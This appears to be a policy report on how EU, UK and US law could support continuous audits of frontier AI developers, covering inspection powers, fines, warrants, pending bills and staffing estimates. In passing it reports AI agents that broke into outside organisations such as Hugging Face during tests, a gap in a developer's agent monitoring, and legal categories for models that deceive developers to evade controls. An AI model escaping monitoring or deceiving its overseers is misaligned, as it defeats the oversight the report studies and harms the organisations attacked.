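Articles 91 to 93 and the procedural rules contain no power to enter a model developer's offices or make its staff attend interviews. *Recital 164*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the AI Office's investigative tools as requests for information, evaluations and requests for measures.

Employee-level access to a model over a secure connection could replace part of an inspection, but not a conversation with the engineer who accepted a worrying test result. Article 91 lets a company's lawyers answer requests for information. The AI Office can propose a "structured dialogue" about internal tests and safeguards before it requests access, but Article 92 doesn't let it choose which employees take part.

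The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines, goes further. It lets the Commission inspect a company's premises and ask staff for explanations there, and it requires those companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act. Officials could therefore inspect OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on minors or elections. However, the act doesn't regulate how companies build or train models, as Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface points out in an analysis cited in the newsletter.

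The AI Act may provide another route to inspection. The original 2024 version of Article 75 gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority, including unannounced visits, over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. This route covers finished systems such as chatbots, so it wouldn't obviously let an inspector examine agents that a company uses only for its own research.

### Ordering repairs and imposing fines

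Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are closer to orders, because a developer can be fined for ignoring one. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

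In response to a gap like the one METR's employee found in Anthropic's monitoring, the AI Office could demand records of the monitoring. If the records were insufficient, it could evaluate the model with employee-level access, and then require a repair if it found a serious risk. A cooperative company would probably fix the fault long before a repair was required, but a company that resisted could argue that the Act entitles officials to examine the model, not the separate software that monitors it.

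The Commission can act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. It can then order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, but the procedural rules provide for this only before it opens formal proceedings. Uuk called that limit arbitrary when it appeared in the draft, and it remains in the final text. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can still use Article 93, though officials may need to complete an evaluation first.

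The maximum fine, under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, is

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million.

The Commission can fine a developer that it finds has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, withheld information or model access, given misleading answers, or ignored a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

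For a large company, 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. A company that expected to lose more than that by withdrawing its best model might prefer to pay the fine. A daily penalty would make this much less attractive, because the cost would keep rising until the company complied. Article 101 and the procedural rules mention "periodic penalty payments", but Uuk observes that neither the Act nor the draft rules set grounds, a procedure or maximum amounts for them. The final rules don't set these either.

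Fines also take time, because the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission may also reopen a closed case, which suits a continuous audit. It may do so if the company broke its commitments, if the decision rested on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks changed significantly.

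### Keeping evidence confidential

Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, or they can lose their appointment. If a case could end in a fine, the accused company may see the evidence against it. The Commission normally shows unredacted files only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents to the company. This restriction helps protect any competitor's secrets in the file.

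Industry and campaigners criticised the draft for opposing reasons. CCIA Europe's *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection for models. Uuk wanted the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default, out of concern that a small business might be afraid to complain about the developer whose model it depends on. Uuk also wanted summaries of evaluations to be published. The final rules include neither of Uuk's proposals, and without published summaries the public may never learn what an evaluation found.

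### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act sets few deadlines for developers to update their evidence. The 2025 Code of Practice fills part of this gap for developers that sign it. When they release a model with systemic risk, they give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They update the report if that reasoning no longer holds. For their most capable models, they update it at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

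At the recent pace of major releases, a new model and its report would often arrive before the six-month update to the previous report was due. The updates matter more when a developer keeps a model on the market longer and continues to change it.

Signatories also agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the audit. The developer chooses the evaluators, whereas under Article 92 the Commission chooses them.

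The Code is voluntary. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and those that haven't must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The AI Office can monitor whether signatories keep their promises, and the Commission takes those promises into account when it sets a fine.

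### Enforcement since August 2026

In the year before its powers took effect, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and intends to use formal powers where the dialogues aren't enough. They are probably the closest the EU has come to giving AI developers the continuous supervision that large banks receive.

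The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, from the viewpoint of a lawyer who represents developers. They were titled "Simple request for information", but he found them less simple than the title suggests. He infers that the AI Office expected companies to have already checked which of the Act's categories their models belong to, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

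The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. It could use what it learns from them to decide what to ask next, which partly makes up for its lack of interviews.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's laboratory incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the AI Office sent them because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The power to demand more is a practical advantage over a voluntary audit, where the evaluator has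 to accept what the company offers.

In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

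OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, so if the Commission opens a case, it will have taken at least five months to do so. A frontier developer could release a new model in that time. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. The powers didn't exist until August, which excuses some of the delay, but the delay still suggests that formal proceedings will be too slow to be the routine part of a continuous audit.

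### Whether the Act covers laboratory accidents

The Commission may also face the objection that the Act does not apply to models still being tested. The Act exempts models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. One of its recitals, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), also excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during tests, lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

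The Commission has some good replies. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's separate exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies' systems. But the Act seems to define such tests as planned trials, so a developer could answer that an accidental escape isn't one.

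The word "sole" may matter too, because a company that uses an unreleased model to write code for its commercial products is arguably doing more than research with it. If the courts accept that argument, the AI Office could examine many of the agents that developers use internally.

This question matters more for a continuous audit than the size of the fines. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, the AI Office could test a public chatbot every month and still have no authority over the internal agents that attacked Hugging Face.

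### The UK: testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested frontier models since 2023. No statute gives it authority over developers, so it relies on companies agreeing to have their models tested.

Testing by agreement can produce useful evidence, as the institute's cybersecurity exercise with Claude Mythos 5 did. But a developer can legally refuse further tests or withhold its next model, even if it allowed earlier tests, and the institute can't compel it to provide access. The institute also can't demand internal documents, question employees, order a repair, delay a release or impose a fine.

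British law gives stronger powers to the data protection regulator, which can order a compulsory audit by sending a company an "assessment notice". The notice can require the company to admit officials to its premises, show them documents and equipment, and make willing staff available for interview. Because these powers concern personal data, they could help the regulator find out how a chatbot company stores users' conversations, but not whether its agents can escape monitoring. Parliament could use them as a model for an AI law, since they include the entry powers missing from the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

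The UK government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, reintroduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in March 2025. The bill would create an AI authority and require businesses to let accredited third parties audit their processes and systems.

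That duty would cover practices as well as products. It would apply to any business that develops, deploys or uses AI, so a dentist who uses an AI scheduling assistant could have the same duty as a frontier developer. Bills of this kind rarely pass without the government's support.

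## What US law allows regulators to do

No American law gives officials a standing right to inspect how a company develops AI. California and Illinois require frontier developers to disclose information at set intervals, and Illinois will require an annual audit. Federal agencies have extended older powers over exports and consumer protection to particular releases and incidents. Together these laws provide some of the powers a continuous audit needs, mainly the power to require regular reports and impose fines. They don't let officials inspect a laboratory without notice or test internal models whenever the evidence looks odd.

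### Duties in California and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a risk framework, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on their assessments of catastrophic risk.

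The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public doesn't see them. An official who compared four of them could notice if the company's own estimate of risk was rising, but couldn't check that estimate without the underlying test data.

The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a developer could argue that a similar event needn't be reported. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger.

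California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The law's protection for whistleblowers and the embarrassment of breaking a published promise probably deter companies more than the fine does.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028, which California does not, and sets penalties of up to $3 million. The audits will check only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer could skip an important test and still pass if its framework didn't include it.

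### Borrowed federal powers

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the federal powers that might apply to frontier AI and concluded that they couldn't provide comprehensive oversight without new legislation. In 2026, federal officials showed that they could still do a lot without it.

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company couldn't restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports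 these events and cites an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Early access lets officials test a finished model for a few weeks. It doesn't show them how the developer monitors its agents, and it doesn't cover models the developer never plans to release. It also depends on the developer's cooperation, although a developer that has seen a competitor lose 19 days of sales may not feel free to refuse.

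Export controls are compulsory, but they apply to transfers of technology. They cover software and data as well as goods, and can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export. Because a public chatbot reaches users abroad, an export restriction can also restrict its release. Officials may inspect the records exporters must keep, but they don't gain a general right to ask about a developer's safety work, such as whether its safety team investigated last month's alerts.

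The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can look further inside a company. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It might have a case against a developer that falsely told customers it monitored all its agents, but the same gap in monitoring would be much harder to fit under consumer protection law if the developer had said nothing. An FTC investigation also ends at some point, whereas a continuous audit is supposed to keep going.

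However, a settlement can lead to repeated audits. After the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy, the company agreed in 2011 to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. PwC, the assessor for 2015 to 2017, found the controls effective, although Facebook had learned during that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. A similar settlement could require audits of an AI developer for decades, but the FTC would first have to build a case against that company.

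Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, is the nearest thing in US law to a standing right to information. It lets the president collect information for national defence by regulation or subpoena. President Biden relied on the Act in a 2023 order that required developers to report "on an ongoing basis" about training, the security of model weights and safety tests. Critics objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction, an argument that Bullock and colleagues considered legally dubious. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress renews the Act for only a few years at a time, so the Act is a poor basis for an audit that has to compare results over many years.

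### Whether inspectors would need a warrant

Congress could pass a law that lets inspectors enter a developer's offices. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution would still limit how they used that power, because it forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court set the general rule that federal inspectors need a warrant to inspect a business without the owner's consent. A safety inspector wanted to examine the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm. Nobody had complained about the firm, and the owner refused to admit the inspector without a warrant. The Court sided with the owner but made this kind of warrant easy to get. An inspector doesn't need evidence of a violation and can instead show a judge that the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, such as a schedule based on the risks of each industry.

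*New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned an exception for "closely regulated" industries. Police officers searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and found stolen cars. The court upheld the search and set three conditions for such laws:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
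- The law must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

The court narrowed this exception in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and owners who refused could be arrested on the spot. The court struck the ordinance down because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, saying it had only ever put four industries in that category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard.

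Under current law, an inspector who wanted to check whether a frontier developer monitors its AI agents would probably need a warrant if the company refused her entry. The Supreme Court has exempted a few closely regulated industries from the warrant requirement, but AI isn't one of them. There has been little regulation of AI, and the justices in *Patel* wanted to keep the exception narrow.

The government would have a respectable counterargument. In *Patel*, the court noted that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare, which is harder to say of a model that can help design a weapon. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the court also rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation can count as closely regulated. It said such a rule would produce absurd results for new industries such as nuclear power.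 If Congress made developers register, meet detailed safety standards and accept regular inspections, the government would have a stronger case for treating AI like mining rather than hotels.

Even then, the inspection law would have to meet the conditions in *Burger*. Preventing catastrophes is a substantial interest. Necessity is harder to show, because surprise matters for a monitoring system that staff can change in seconds but much less for the minutes of last year's board meetings. A law that let inspectors look at anything at any hour would probably fail the third condition, but one that limited them to working hours and to systems relevant to catastrophic risk would have a better chance.

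A regulator that needed warrants could still make surprise visits, because a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. Visiting each of five frontier developers twice a year, at random times, would require only ten warrants a year. Congress could sensibly require warrants from the start, rather than make the whole system depend on an exception to the warrant requirement that might not apply.

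Demands for documents raise fewer constitutional problems than visits. An agency can issue a subpoena without a warrant, as long as the company can challenge it in court before being punished. Requirements to file regular reports raise even fewer problems. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. A required feed of monitoring data is more like those reports than like a search of the company's offices, though a court might object if the feed included users' private conversations.

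Using private auditors may not exempt Congress from the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to private railways that tested their workers for drugs under federal rules. If the law compels a developer to give an auditor access, the developer could argue that the auditor also acts for the government. A statute would be safer if it let the developer contest a demand before fines began to accumulate.

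Trade secret law limits what officials may publish more than what they may see. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals one it had promised to protect. A company has a much weaker claim if the law specified in advance how officials would use the information. An audit statute should therefore state from the beginning who will see each report and what the public version will contain.

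### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create two audits that assess different things.

The first, for "large" developers, would be a yearly compliance check like the Illinois audit. The bill would also require a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, so a developer could no longer pass by promising very little.

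The second audit would examine whether the safeguards of "very large" developers are good enough. An independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a government licence, would assess each developer continuously and report at least every six months. The assessment would have to cover models used only inside the company. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the auditor would send a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, check a repair or follow a significant change in risk.

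Both kinds of auditor would be entitled to access the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. A developer could make the annual auditor read files on its premises and forbid note-taking. Any security rules for the licensed verifier would have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier's report would have to describe any important limit on access. A very large developer that refused access could owe $1 million a day. A month's penalty would be $30 million, or about half a day's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

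The verifier's report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Officials could ask to see the original and the evidence behind it.

If a verifier found a gap like the one in Anthropic's monitoring, the developer would have 14 days to explain its plan, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. But the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. If the gap meant the developer had broken a promise in its framework, the attorney general could seek a fine and a court order. Otherwise officials might have to rely on publicity until the danger became imminent. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by writing detailed monitoring standards into the minimum requirements.

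At that extreme, the bill is much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the release, development or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days. The company could get a hearing inside the department, but ordinary court review would have to wait until a final order replaced the provisional one. Final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could use a different power to restrict a model on the same grounds. That might prevent a repeat of the June dispute, unless officials gave a different reason for using export controls.

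The bill would also improve incident reporting. A theft of model weights or a loss of control would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

The bill's definition of a large company leaves a serious gap. A company counts as large only if it has both spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. A well-funded company that built powerful models for its own use and sold almost nothing would escape both audits.

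The other gap is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. These models could fall outside the assessments and the emergency power unless they were modified versions of a larger model. California's law uses the same threshold.

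### Two other proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that federal teams test models while a separate team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, examines each developer's practices. The testers might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold without any response from the company, and the examiners might find that the company had never run the test.

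Licensed private auditors could join later, once officials certified that enough of them existed. They could check whether a developer followed its framework, but only the government would decide whether the framework was adequate. ARI expects the government to keep the necessary expertise but eventually to have too few people to do every examination. Developers would also report quarterly on how far AI had automated their own research, and would report any material change within four business days.

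| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Private auditors, with a government licence for the largest developers | Government examiners, possibly joined later by accredited private auditors |
| How often | Yearly for compliance, and at least every six months for adequacy | Continuous examination, with scheduled reviews and extra ones after incidents or tips |
| Access | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | Tests of models, inspection of practices, and records of automated research |
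| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, for up to 45 days before a final order | Senior officials, for 72 hours unless they ask a court for longer |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on the same subjects | Leaves states free to demand more |

The blueprint is closer to a continuous audit, and it would work even if no private market developed. But it is much less detailed than a bill and doesn't specify what happens when a company refuses to admit an examiner, which is when the law on warrants would matter.

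Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Requiring the government to go to court first protects companies from arbitrary orders like those of June, but it could delay action by days in an emergency. ARI's version, in which an order takes effect at once and a judge reviews it soon afterwards, deals better with both dangers.

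Another bill would give the government power to stop AI models without providing for audits. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes how it would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. Officials would still need a way to learn that a model had become dangerous.

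### State laws and the prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act's effect on state law is its most disputed feature. In June its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a longer draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but considered it harmful overall because of its sweeping effect on state laws.

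The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which could weaken a state's argument that its existing law isn't new. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, praised the change and the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to overriding state safeguards and notes that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

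As introduced, the bill sets no delay before it overrides state law, but it would give the Under Secretary 180 days to create the federal reporting system, so California could stop receiving quarterly summaries months before the federal government received any.

None of these proposals is law. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee passed another Obernolte bill, which would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

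Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but wouldn't end the patchwork of state laws.

Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged in mid-2027, the first verifier's report might not arrive until mid-2029. The Under Secretary would have six months to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, whose first report could take six months more. The duty to hire a verifier would never begin if no organisation qualified for a licence.

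## How many staff and how much money it would take

A shortage of qualified auditors could stall the FRONTIER Act, and it already limits what European officials can do with the powers they gained in August 2026. The number of staff a regulator needs depends mainly on how many companies it monitors closely. Monitoring the few frontier developers would probably take 100 to 200 people, while monitoring every maker of medical AI in the same way would take thousands.

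### What regulators have now

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers over frontier models and needs staff to exercise them. Before those powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

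Other counts of the people who examine frontier models are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. According to Uuk, the New York Times reported about 40 in the safety unit in September. A second unit handles regulation and compliance, and the two units have 71 people combined, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. About half of the AI Office's staff therefore work outside these two units.

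The office is gaining staff, but slowly. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis describes about 40 new posts across the two units, which the Commission expects to become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts, and if so, much of the new team didn't exist when enforcement began. Filling them all would bring the two units to about 111 people. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* mentions a plan to hire 53 people, partly to run a regulatory sandbox. The two plans may overlap.

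The UK institute had more staff and more initial funding than the EU AI Office. About half a year before the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, Voss counted around 85 people at the AI Office, with only about 30 working on the AI Act, and put the UK institute at over 150. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites initial funding of £100 million for the UK institute and €46.5 million for the AI Office. The US center started with much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024.

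The UK therefore has the larger technical team, while the EU has the compulsory powers.

### Where the figure of 160 comes from

In September 2026, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had signed an open letter asking the Commission to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* attributes the same target to a report by the think tank Pour Demain. Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models.

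The target is 160 people supervising models, not 160 across the whole AI Office, which already has more than 140 staff. Growing from 36 people in mid-2026 to 160 at the start of 2030 means adding about 35 people a year, on top of replacing those who leave, which is close to repeating the current recruitment round every year. Voss wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

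AI Founders concludes that with the present 36 officials, enforcement will be selective and will mostly follow complaints, so a company's main risk is that somebody reports it. Systematic checks, which a continuous audit would need, would become realistic once the team reached about half of the requested 160.

Other letters make the same case without giving a number. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed one asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over the most capable models, according to CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia. In a November letter, three groups, including Pour Demain, explain why officials need their own technical staff. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations,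 such as how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests.

### An estimate for the frontier developers

A regulator needs a dedicated team for each developer and a pool of specialists whom the teams share:

staff = developers × team size + shared specialists.

In 2014, the Federal Reserve had dedicated teams of 15 to 20 people at each of eight large banks, or 120 to 160 people in total. Teams of the same size at three to six frontier developers would require 45 to 120 people.

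The shared pool would include experts in biological weapons, cyberattacks, the inner workings of models and the security of their weights, along with lawyers and people who maintain the regulator's computers. Every team will need a virologist, for example, but only for a few weeks a year. Eight specialties with five people each would make a pool of 40.

| Assumption | Developers | Team for each | Shared specialists | Total |
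|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light supervision | 3 | 8 | 20 | 44 |
| Smaller bank-style teams | 3 | 15 | 40 | 85 |
| Smaller teams, five developers | 5 | 15 | 40 | 115 |
| Larger teams, five developers | 5 | 20 | 60 | 160 |
| Larger teams, six developers | 6 | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| The frontier becomes crowded | 12 | 20 | 60 | 300 |

Bank teams are an imperfect guide to the staff needed for AI developers. A large bank has more employees and more separate businesses than an AI developer, which suggests that a developer would need a smaller team. But the 2014 figure leaves out examiners from other agencies who work at the same banks, so it understates how many officials oversee each one. The Federal Reserve has also begun cutting its staff, so its teams may now be smaller.

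Another way to estimate the size of the team is to add up the work. The table below does this for one developer, using the size of real projects from 2026 where possible. It counts 44 working weeks in a year.

| Work in a year | Basis | People needed, full-time |
|---|---|---|
| One deep study of a model's behaviour | Six people for four months, like Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 2.0 |
| A test of internal monitoring every quarter | Two people for three weeks, like the review of OpenAI's monitoring | 0.5 |
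| Reviews of three major releases | Six people for eight weeks each (assumed team size) | 3.3 |
| Reading reports, watching data feeds and meeting staff | Assumed | 3.0 |
| Incidents and checks on repairs | Assumed | 1.0 |
| Total | | 9.8 |

Ten people could do this work if nobody was ever ill, in training or managing the others, and if the developer had an ordinary year. A team of 15 therefore looks reasonable for one developer. A team of eight would have to skip some of the work, probably the deep study.

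Auditing five developers with bank-style teams would take 115 to 160 staff in total. The open letter's figure is at the top of that range. The AI Office's safety unit would have to grow to roughly three or four times its present size, a large increase for one unit, though it would still be small for an agency. The 111 people planned for the two units come close to the lower figure, but some of them have to enforce other parts of the Act.

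The number of developers affects staffing most. Going from five to ten would add 75 to 100 people, while a new specialty in the shared pool would add about five. The AI Office's remit also extends beyond the American companies, and McNeil names the Chinese developer DeepSeek among those the office will monitor.

### Why the same sum fails for medical devices

The FDA had authorised 903 AI devices by August 2024, and it has authorised more since. If the average maker had two of them, there would be about 450 makers. Giving each a team of 15 would take 6,750 people, not counting shared specialists. Even if the average maker had five devices, there would be about 180 makers, and their teams would take 2,700 people.

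Most of these companies are far smaller than a frontier developer and wouldn't need 15 examiners, but even two for each of 450 makers would require 900. If each examiner covered ten makers, the regulator would need 45, and each maker would get about 22 working days of attention a year. That is enough for a decent annual audit and some follow-up questions, but it isn't continuous in any useful sense, because the examiner would spend nine days out of ten on other companies.

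The expected benefit is also smaller, since most of these products can do only limited harm and hospitals can do some of the checking. A regulator could therefore audit only a few makers continuously, such as those whose software acts without a doctor's review.

### Why national authorities matter in the EU

The EU splits the work along similar lines. According to Politis, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles those used by EU institutions. The AI Office is therefore responsible for the few large developers, while member states supervise the many smaller companies and the organisations that use their products.

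EU member states are late in setting up their half of the enforcement system. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would serve as their single contact point for market surveillance. The deadline was 2 August 2025. In epicenter.works' *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, campaigners appealed to EU leaders about the delays. Naming a contact point is the easy part, since a country can do it without hiring anyone who understands AI.

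The delay in setting up national authorities does little to stop the AI Office from examining OpenAI or Anthropic, but it makes problems with products built on their models harder to detect. Suppose a small company builds a tool for screening job applicants on a frontier model, and the tool starts rejecting older applicants after the developer updates the model. The national authority should notice the rejections and ask the AI Office what changed. In a country without a working authority, the AI Office may learn of the problem only through a complaint. EU legislators have postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. This gives countries that are behind more time, but also reduces the pressure on them to hurry.

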